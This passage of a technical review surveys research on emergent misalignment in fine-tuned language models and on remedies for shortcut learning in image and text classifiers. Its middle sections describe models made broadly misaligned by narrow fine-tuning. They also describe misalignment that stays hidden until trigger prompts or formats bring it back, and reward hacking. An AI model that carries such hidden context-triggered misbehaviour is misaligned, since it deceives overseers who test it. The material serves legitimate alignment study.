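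A model can learn to give bad medical advice without otherwise changing its behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects. They compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning finds, in which those answers change too. The general solution reached a lower training loss for an update of the same size (parameter norm). Random disturbances also raised its loss less, so it was more stable.

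A small calculation, invented here, shows how the general solution can be cheaper. Suppose one internal feature stands for recklessness and can affect answers on every subject, while another is active only on medical questions. Training has to raise the score of a reckless medical answer by 1. Let *b* be the change to the weight on the general feature, which has a strength of 3, and *m* the change to the weight on the medical feature, which has a strength of 1. The requirement is

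3b + m = 1

The narrow solution is b = 0 and m = 1, with a squared size b² + m² of 1. The smallest solution is b = 0.3 and m = 0.1, with a squared size of 0.1, and it raises the score of reckless answers on every other subject by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Gradient descent from zero goes straight to the smallest solution because each step changes b three times as much as m. If the strengths were reversed, the score on other subjects would rise by 0.1.

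The result therefore depends on what the model represents strongly before fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The copies also varied in out-of-context reasoning, tested by asking them to name an anonymous city from statements about its location. The researchers conjecture that the representations behind both kinds of generalisation can break down and recover during pre-training. This fits the idea that wanted and unwanted transfer both rely on representations the model already has, though it does not show that they rely on the same ones.

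Different fine-tuned models also seem to use some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads (the units that move information between words) by their connection to misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a model that learns to give bad advice on one topic tends to give bad advice on others, but the effect falls sharply when the model is tested on a different kind of task.

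*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the reason for the broad spread is still contested, and that measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

### Stopping before the broad change

If a model learns the task first and becomes misaligned later, a developer can stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving copies of each model over 40 training steps. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of a model trained on secure code. In five runs, this copy had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%, and the average across all seven was 93%. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached 93% by step 8 and then quickly became misaligned.

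OpenAI does not give customers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained it with 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%.

Early stopping failed on the medical data. The last safe copy had made only 39% of the training progress on average, and none of the 11 models with a safe copy had one that reached 90%. The 67% success rate for medical training in the paper's abstract refers to truthfulness. Seven models scored worse after medical training on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs. Six of them had a safe copy, and in four of those six (67%) it had made at least 90% of the progress. The seventh had no safe copy, so early stopping preserved truthfulness in four of the seven cases.

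Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, seem to contradict the results on code. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. In general, the lower a run's training loss, the more misaligned the model was. They also looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was better aligned. With 24 test questions, the largest alignment gap in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the original gap was probably noise.

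However, the two papers address different questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. Early stopping leaves the training loss higher, and Schreiber and Goldstein judged how much learning it sacrifices by whether the model could write insecure code. A model may already be able to do that while its loss is still falling, because the loss also depends on how much probability it assigns to the exact wording of each example. For the medical data, Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by the loss, which may be one reason the separation disappeared.

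The data also differ. Financial advice is closer to medical advice than to code, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not separate the medical task from the broad change either. The consistently misaligned models in their code experiment were also at least seven times as large as the one Zhang and colleagues used. These differences are enough to explain the conflict, but confirming that would require an experiment with insecure code, large models and varied schedules.

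Mukherjee and colleagues offer a further explanation for why the broad change can seem to come late. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to adopt a persona, meaning a consistent pattern of behaviour such as giving unsafe advice. They then compared how often the persona appeared in the training subject and in other subjects. If p is the first rate and q the second, the results lay close to a line

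Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). For each pair of subjects, the line was roughly the same for most models. Changes to the learning rate, the length of training and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mainly moved a model along it.

In an invented example with α = −2.5 and β = 0.8, the rates would be:

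| Unsafe answers in the training subject | Unsafe answers in another subject |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 99% | 26% |

At 90%, the model has almost finished learning the task by the usual measures, but the rest of the training nearly quadruples the spread. The broad change would seem to come late, even though both changes began at the start of training. Stopping at 90% is still worthwhile if the developer can do without the last 9 percentage points, but it does not mean that training has separated the two behaviours.

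When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, unsafe behaviour spread less than when they updated only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. In one Qwen model, training only the last three layers also lowered the line's slope, β, by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers, while varying the strength of weight decay changed it by at most 0.13. Flattery, however, spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained. They tested spread only between subjects people ask for advice on, so the results may not carry over to insecure code.

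### Keeping a persona out of training

Nadaf tried to stop a Qwen model from using a general representation of recklessness while it learned. To find that representation, Nadaf gave the model each response in a set twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The responses were identical, so differences in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The main differences formed a subspace, a small set of directions within the 5,120 dimensions of the activations.

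Nadaf did this separately for four subjects, including medicine and code. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model had this structure before any harmful fine-tuning, as it must have if the explanation based on existing representations is correct. Most of the structure lay outside the directions that represented writing style.

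Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed the subspace from its activations at every step, using the same projection as for a single direction. None of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same dimension was removed instead. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment that increased with the amount added, up to 45.4%. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

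When the persona subspace was removed from the weight gradient, so that training could not change the weights along those directions, the misalignment rate was almost the same (26.6% of answers, against 26.7% without the restriction). This may be because training can strengthen the persona signal without changing the weights along those directions. It can change an early layer along other directions, and the existing weights in later layers can convert that change into a stronger persona signal. Projecting the subspace out of the activations removes that signal wherever it comes from.

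The successful projection also prevented the model from learning the task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0. With the restriction on weight gradients, the score was 0.819, but the broad misalignment remained. Nadaf had required in advance that the narrow behaviour stay within five percentage points, so the method failed that test. The measures of narrow behaviour and broad misalignment are not independent, since both come from the same alignment score, and anything that makes all answers safer will lower both. Giving reckless medical advice may also be one part of being reckless, in which case no method could remove all recklessness and keep the advice.

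Nadaf did not test whether the projection also blocked wanted transfer. The model's coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the projection did not ruin its ability to write. But Nadaf ran no general capability test on this model and cannot rule out that the projection removed its ability to represent characters of any kind. A useful test would be to fine-tune a model on careful medical advice, with the projection in place, and check whether its financial advice also became more careful.

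The results come from one model and one researcher. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that similar projections reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) had earlier removed directions during training, which cut misalignment by a factor of about ten. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the trade-off between alignment and task performance as better than with early stopping. But a person has to interpret the directions for each model and choose which to remove, and the directions come from a fine-tuning run that has already produced a misaligned model.

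### Explaining the behaviour away

Another way to prevent the broad change is to make the unwanted trait likely by temporary means during fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning builds less of it into the model. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction. For example, the developer might add "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each example of insecure code during fine-tuning, then remove it when the model is in use. The developer can also use a persona vector, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait, adding it to the activations during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in "Persona vectors" (2025).

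*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as ways to explain a trait away. A trait's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it appears and the probability that it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that they start at −4 (a probability of 2%) and must reach +3 (95%) to fit the training data. Ordinary training has to add 7, and if all of that increase spreads, the trait appears 95% of the time everywhere. If an instruction already raises the log-odds by 6, training only has to add 1, and the model ends at −3 (about 5%) without the instruction.

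The same arithmetic suggests why the opposite approach, steering the model away from the trait during training, can fail. If the developer steers away by 2, the log-odds start at −6 and training has to add 9. When the steering ends, the log-odds are +5, higher than with ordinary training. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt observed this kind of reversal in a seven-billion-parameter model, where steering away from a persona raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. Projection removes whatever training adds along those directions, so training cannot compensate in the same way.

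Chen, Arditi and colleagues also tried penalising movement along a persona vector during training, but the model learned the trait through other directions. The network can therefore represent a trait in more than one way, which limits any method that relies on a single vector.

Bhalla and colleagues extend the idea to training on a reward, where the best possible model satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

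Here π₀ is the probability of answer *y* to question *x* before training, *r* is the reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate traits, a developer can subtract the contribution of flattery without changing those of honesty and helpfulness, provided the traits are statistically independent. If helpful answers in the data also tend to be flattering, part of the measured flattery score reflects helpfulness, and subtracting that score reduces both flattery and helpfulness.

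The researchers tested four interventions on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance by rewriting the responses to 5% of the training prompts. Inoculation prompting, steering towards the trait, and subtracting the trait from the reward all reduced the planted traits substantially in most cases. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread throughout a response. The researchers knew which traits to target, but they also developed a way to search a dataset for traits that distinguish its preferred answers.

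### Misalignment that returns with the context

Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. The main drawback is that the behaviour can return. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction as the inoculation. The resulting models became misaligned when given harmless instructions, including one to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

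They also applied inoculation to the Hitler data, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, most of the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Adding the instruction back raised the inoculated models' rate to close to 100%. In some models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the behaviour back.

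Diluting the harmful data with good examples has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code.

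In another mixture, recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes contained fish, none of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned if someone complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were if the trip was a fishing trip. The model had learned to separate harmful from harmless examples using a shortcut, the presence of fish, which is irrelevant to how it should treat someone who is bored.

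The calculation with *b* and *m* shows how this can happen. Good examples on other subjects push *b* towards zero because they penalise general recklessness. The model then has to rely on some feature that separates the bad examples from the good ones, and a Python format or a mention of fish may be easier to use than the harmful intent behind the bad examples. More varied data can rule out particular features, but the developer has to anticipate which ones the model might use.

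Early stopping can leave similar misalignment behind. Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial instructions to models whose fine-tuning they had stopped early. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Under several such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and about twice the secure version's rate. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in the DeepSeek model but only hidden it in the Qwen model.

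Some kinds of training leave less misalignment behind. GPT-4o models that had learned insecure code and were then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation gave misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases when asked for Python strings. Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated GPT-4.1 while it learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When later given the exact inoculation prompt, the model was misaligned about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and about 22% if the answers had come from another model. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a model normally trains on its own answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced misalignment there. It did not help every model, however.

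A developer may be able to predict which instructions are risky. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when its activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and that comparing activations predicts this better than comparing the texts alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine unsafe behaviour with an invented token, but the behaviour still spread. On questions outside the training subject, its rate rose from 0.17 to 0.37 when the instructions mentioned a quarantine, even though the token was absent.

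Inoculation can also suppress traits that the developer wants to keep, if they occur in the same examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a stratified form of the method to preserve wanted traits and narrow the range of prompts that trigger unwanted ones. It compared the two forms under six kinds of prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait was weaker on average with the stratified form in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

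*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a more direct way to limit how far a trained behaviour spreads. Experiments with four behaviours and two models showed that behaviour learned under a special instruction spreads less when the persona in that instruction is further from the model's default. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that preserves the model's default behaviour while it learns under the instruction. In reinforcement learning, this suppressed reward hacking without reducing the gains in accuracy. The experiments used only fixed instructions at the start of a conversation, and the researchers leave open whether the method works when the context builds up over several turns.

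## Experiments: classifiers trained with a known shortcut

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of which rule a model learned than language models do. Researchers can put the core feature and the shortcut in the same picture, change one, and count how often the classifier's answer changes. When a language model becomes reckless after narrow fine-tuning, they have to work out the rule from its answers.

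These experiments usually use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. As in the earlier waterbird example, the type of bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 95% show a bird on the matching background, about 185 show a landbird on water, and about 55 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

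A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures like those in the training set and wrong on every exception. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier gets wrong most often. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a small convolutional network on versions of Waterbirds that had the same total number of pictures but different shares of exceptions.

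| Exceptions in training | Accuracy, landbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

With 5% exceptions, the network recognised 91% of the test waterbirds on water but only 46% of the same birds on land, so the background caused the difference. Worst-group accuracy measures more than the shortcut, because even with no link between bird and background (first row), the network did worse on waterbirds, which are rarer in the training set. Surprisingly, a network that had never seen an exception (last row) still got some of them right, so it must have used the bird to some extent.

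### Retraining only the last layer

Researchers had often attributed poor worst-group accuracy to the network's representation and tried to train a better one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) focused instead on the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. They first tested ordinary Waterbirds networks on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the networks that relied on the background had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

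The remedy is therefore to train the network in the ordinary way, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a smaller set of held-out examples in which every group is the same size. The earlier layers stay unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
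| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic or neutral comment | mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell partly because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, where the background is a good predictor of the label. When Le and colleagues repeated the method on Waterbirds and measured average accuracy on the balanced test set, it rose from 83% to 87%. Giving up the shortcut therefore lowers accuracy by a few percentage points when the mixture of pictures is the same as in training, but raises it when birds appear on any background.

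Much of what these networks learned about birds may have come from training before Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) started from random weights, and retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the Waterbirds exceptions only from 67.4% to 73.3%. They used a smaller network and a different measure, so the results are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that last-layer retraining depends heavily on good features from earlier training.

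Retraining the last layer also had less effect on the texture bias that the whole network had learned from ImageNet. Networks trained on those photographs tend to classify by texture, and when texture and shape disagreed, one such network classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised this rate to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the entire network on the altered pictures had given a rate of 81.4% and an ImageNet accuracy of 60.3%.

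### When a last layer can cancel the background

A small example, invented here, shows what a linear layer can and cannot do. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers:

h₁ = b + g and h₂ = b − g

h₁ and h₂ are entangled because each depends on both the bird and the background. A layer that uses only h₁ gets every common picture right but gives every exception a score of zero. But h₁ + h₂ = 2b, so a layer that weights the two equally ignores the background. Training on balanced examples favours these equal weights.

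Now suppose h₁ = b + g and h₂ = 2b + 2g. Any weighted sum is a multiple of b + g, which is zero for both kinds of exception, so no choice of weights can tell them apart. In general, if the representation is b·u + g·v, the layer needs weights w with w·v = 0 and w·u ≠ 0 to use the bird and ignore the background. Such weights exist unless the bird's direction u is a multiple of the background's direction v.

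Between these extremes, the background can be cancelled, but doing so weakens the signal about the bird. If h₁ = b + g and h₂ = b + 0.9g, then h₂ − 0.9h₁ = 0.1b, which keeps only a tenth of that signal. With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each of h₁ and h₂, this combination would classify about 77% of pictures correctly. Using h₂ alone would give about 84% on the exceptions and nearly 100% on the common pictures, so it has the higher worst-group accuracy even though it still uses the background.

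The last layer can also fail because its input features combine bird and background nonlinearly. If one unit is active only for waterbirds on water and another only for landbirds on land, both units are zero for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water, so the last layer cannot tell these two groups apart.

### Removing the background with full knowledge of it

Researchers who know exactly where the background is in each picture can try to delete the neurons that respond to it. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, did this with three networks that had never been trained on Waterbirds. They used a segmentation program to mark the bird in each training picture, and calculated how strongly the bird's pixels influenced each neuron compared with the background's. They then kept the neurons that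 depended most on the bird and trained a linear classifier on them.

They also tried to separate the two features by changing the coordinates. A linear encoder split each representation into one part for predicting the bird, one for predicting the background, and a remainder. One term in the training loss penalised statistical dependence between the bird and background parts, and another ensured that all three parts together could reconstruct the original representation. The table gives the results for a 50-layer convolutional network.

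| What the classifier used | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 2,048 neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| the 100 neurons that depended most on the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| the encoder's bird part | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| the 20 main directions within that part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| all neurons, trained with balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

Deleting neurons closed only about a third of the gap between the first row and the last, while the encoder closed most of it without lowering average accuracy on the balanced test set. Since a linear encoder followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier, a single last layer could have represented the same solution, but training on the biased pictures produced a different one.

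Deleting neurons did not always help. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, keeping only the neurons that depended most on the bird made the classifier worse, while using the encoder's bird part still improved it. Bird and background information was therefore at least partly separable by direction, but not by neuron.

### Neurons that encode both

Le and colleagues used a neuron spurious score to look for neurons devoted to the shortcut. For each picture, a standard attribution method marks the region that most affects a neuron. The score is the fraction of this region that lies inside the shortcut, averaged over 50 pictures. A score near 1 means the neuron responds to the part of the picture that contains the shortcut.

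Besides Waterbirds, Le and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions. About 47% of the benign training photographs contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. For the test, they pasted patches into malignant photographs, and a small convolutional network classified only 37% of these as malignant. In its last hidden layer, some neurons responded mainly to the patch, some mainly to the lesion, and many to the patch in some photographs and the lesion in others. They then compared three ways to make the network less dependent on the patch.

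- Switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised the worst-group accuracy from 37% to 40% and the average from 84% to 85%.
- Last-layer retraining raised the worst-group accuracy to 71%, while the average fell from 85% to 79%. It set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the mean score hardly changed (0.40 before, 0.39 after).
- A pruning method that switches off connections throughout the network raised the worst-group accuracy to 73% and cut the mean score to 0.18.

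Le and colleagues conclude that last-layer retraining changes how neurons work together without eliminating the shortcut. In the example, h₁ and h₂ both still depend on the background after the new weights cancel its effect. The classifier improves, but later fine-tuning on biased data could make the network use the background again.

Pruning can damage a network's ability to use the core feature. In another experiment, Le and colleagues searched the trained network for a part that still worked when they excluded benign photographs with patches from the data. The resulting network was less affected by patches, but its accuracy on malignant photographs without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. The removed connections had evidently helped it recognise both malignant lesions and patches.

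Vision transformers, which use attention to pass information between all parts of a picture, showed less separation. In the one Le and colleagues examined most closely, the mean score was 0.23 on the skin photographs and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and they found no clear set of neurons devoted to the shortcut. Some attention heads connected patches of colour with the lesion. The score may understate the shortcut's influence, because it measures where a neuron responds and attention moves information away from its original position. Last-layer retraining still worked, raising worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76% on the skin photographs and from 66% to 86% on Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer can therefore compensate for a shortcut even when a network has no neurons devoted to it alone.

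### Mixing caused by averaging

Chew and Wang attribute part of the entanglement in convolutional networks to averaging. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, with one value for each area of the picture, and most networks then average the grid into one number. Suppose a feature has the value 3 at the bird and 5 at the background. The average is 4, the same as for a picture with 5 at the bird and 3 at the background. The network's final layer receives only the average, so it cannot give the two areas different weights.

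To measure the effect, they used a dataset called Dominoes, in which each picture combines an object with a handwritten digit. The object determines the label, and the digit is the shortcut. They replaced the object with one from another picture, then separately replaced the digit, and recorded how much the output changed each time. The core effect percentage is the object's share of the total change:

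100 × (change from object) / (change from object + change from digit)

It was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data in which the digit was uninformative. Within the grids, most individual positions depended almost entirely on either the object or the digit, but the averages depended on both.

The proposed remedy, attention reweighting, replaces the average with a small attention module that weights each position according to the picture. The module and the last layer train together on 1,000 balanced pictures while the rest of the network stays fixed. This raised the core effect percentage to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer and the last layer adjusts more parameters but reached only 85.7%, so the number of trained parameters alone does not explain the improvement.

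The gains in accuracy were smaller. On pictures where the shortcut points to the wrong answer, attention reweighting scored 79.0% on Dominoes and 74.6% on Waterbirds, while last-layer retraining scored 75.6% and 73.3%. Attention reweighting had no clear advantage on coloured digits, where the shape and colour occupy the same pixels. Chew and Wang regard average accuracy as misleading and leave it out of their main comparisons, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the method loses on common pictures.

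### Features unrelated to the label

Balancing the data removes the correlation between background and label, but a network can also learn features that were never correlated with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, call this feature contamination. They showed that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent can learn uncorrelated features together with the predictive ones. The networks then fail when the uncorrelated features change.

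An invented example shows how this can happen. A neuron computes ReLU(w₁b + w₂u), where b is the type of bird as before and u is the picture's brightness. Brightness is 1 for both types of bird, so it gives no information about the label. The neuron starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the training objective rewards higher activation for waterbirds and lower activation for landbirds.

Each waterbird pushes the weights in the direction (1, 1). Without the ReLU, each landbird would push them in the direction (1, −1), and the two effects on the brightness weight would cancel. With the ReLU, the neuron is inactive for landbirds, so they have no effect on its weights. After a step of size 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The neuron still separates the two kinds of bird perfectly at the usual brightness, but on night pictures with u = −3, its output for a waterbird is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

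Zhang and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the representations of a teacher network that generalised to shifted data, but the students still did not generalise as the teacher did. A student can match the teacher's representations on the training inputs and still compute something different on other inputs.

One of Kirichenko and colleagues' controls also shows that removing the correlation is not enough. The network they trained only on birds against grey could not learn to link backgrounds with labels, yet its worst-group accuracy on pictures with real backgrounds was 75.2%, compared with 91.9% for the network trained on an even mixture of real backgrounds. Unfamiliar backgrounds probably disturbed the first network for reasons other than feature contamination, but here, as in feature contamination, a property can lower accuracy without having predicted the label in training.

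### What changes the outcome during training

The relative strength of the two features affects what a network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on their own versions of Dominoes, with a simple digit as the shortcut and a harder image below it as the core feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks got 0% of the mismatched test pictures right. A new last layer could still recover the core feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if the network had to distinguish cars from trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures were exceptions, a new last layer could recover all three kinds of core feature. A few exceptions can therefore make a network learn a feature even if it makes little use of that feature in its predictions.

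Those exceptions have less effect if the network memorises them, as in Bayat and colleagues' model of cows and camels. Memorisation may also explain why Kirichenko and colleagues got better results from retraining the last layer on held-out pictures than on the original training pictures. If a network has memorised an exception, its features already fit that picture, so retraining on it does little to make the new last layer use the bird.

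A large learning rate can increase the influence of training examples that contradict the shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained several kinds of network at many learning rates, in most cases until they fitted every training example. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, up to the point where training became unstable. The worst-group accuracy of a vision transformer on CelebA followed the same pattern.

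Barsbey and colleagues explain this through the network's confidence. Networks tend to learn the shortcut first, and large steps make their scores grow quickly, so the networks soon make confident mistakes on the exceptions. Suppose 5% of the examples are exceptions. If the shortcut's answer leads by 1 in the logits, the exceptions account for about 18% of the total loss. If the lead grows to 4, they account for about 92%, because the loss on the common examples has almost vanished. The updates now mainly correct the exceptions, which weakens the shortcut. With small steps, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

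In their experiments, networks were more accurate when the exceptions had at some point made up a larger share of the loss. This agrees with the explanation, although other effects of the learning rate could contribute. Most of their charts rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. The mechanism works only if the training data contains exceptions. This may be why Schreiber and Goldstein could reduce emergent misalignment with a much lower learning rate. Their insecure-code data contained no examples of harmless behaviour that would penalise the broad change, so with smaller steps, training simply ended before the model had changed as much.

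### Text classifiers

Language models can learn shortcuts of the same kind when developers fine-tune them as classifiers. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted two shortcuts in SST-2, a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative. One put negative examples in capital letters and positive ones in lower case, and the other added a different speaker label to each class. A third shortcut occurs naturally in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. The two sentences often share more words when the second follows from the first.

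The capital-letter shortcut lowered accuracy the most. When 99% of the training examples contained it, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, about the level of guessing. A Gemma model of similar size fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. With the word-overlap shortcut at the same strength, Llama scored 95.8% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 81.1% on balanced data.

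Singh tried to use the models' activations to predict which shortcuts would be harmful. One linear classifier learned to predict the correct label from the activations, and another learned to predict the shortcut. The entanglement score is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, so it is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. Singh reports that high scores coincide with poor accuracy, and that the speaker label does less harm because the models store it in a direction nearly perpendicular to that of the correct label.

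The measurements only partly support this. Capital letters had by far the highest scores, but in the training charts the speaker label scored about 0.08 to 0.15, similar to word overlap. In the same series of experiments, the speaker label caused a gap of 30 percentage points in Llama between text with and without the shortcut, twice the gap from word overlap. The score therefore did not reliably rank the shortcuts by the harm they caused.

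Singh also added a penalty on entanglement to the training loss. The penalty raised accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 percentage points in all four tests with capital letters and word overlap, and lowered it by exactly 0.2 points in both tests with speaker labels. Such uniform differences would be unusual in separate training runs, and Singh labels the variation "illustrative" in the charts meant to show several random seeds. Someone needs to reproduce the gains before a developer relies on them. Last-layer retraining has better support on text, where Kirichenko and colleagues' results for MultiNLI and CivilComments are averages of five runs.

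### Information each remedy requires

All these remedies use some knowledge of the shortcut or depend on examples that contradict it. In the table, group labels record both the correct answer and the shortcut's value for each example.

| Remedy | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | a small held-out set with groups of equal size, which usually requires group labels for that set |
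| Deleting neurons by location | an outline of the core feature or the shortcut in a sample of pictures |
| Darbinyan and colleagues' encoder | group labels for the training set |
| Attention reweighting | 1,000 balanced examples |
| Singh's entanglement penalty | a small balanced set with labels for the shortcut |
| Large learning rate | no labels for training, but some exceptions in the data and a way to choose the rate |

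In practice, a developer needs more than the last row shows. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to choose their settings, even those that train without these labels. A developer who chooses a learning rate by accuracy on biased data may select the network that uses the shortcut best. If the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, the developer also faces the identification problem.

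Some methods try to find the exceptions automatically. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, then a second one that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for a method that used group labels throughout training. But when Singh applied it to Llama with the capital-letter shortcut, the first classifier made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples, so the second had almost nothing new to learn from. Its accuracy on ordinary text was 67.9%, slightly below the 69.6% from ordinary fine-tuning.

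## Experiments: adversarial examples and the features that cause them

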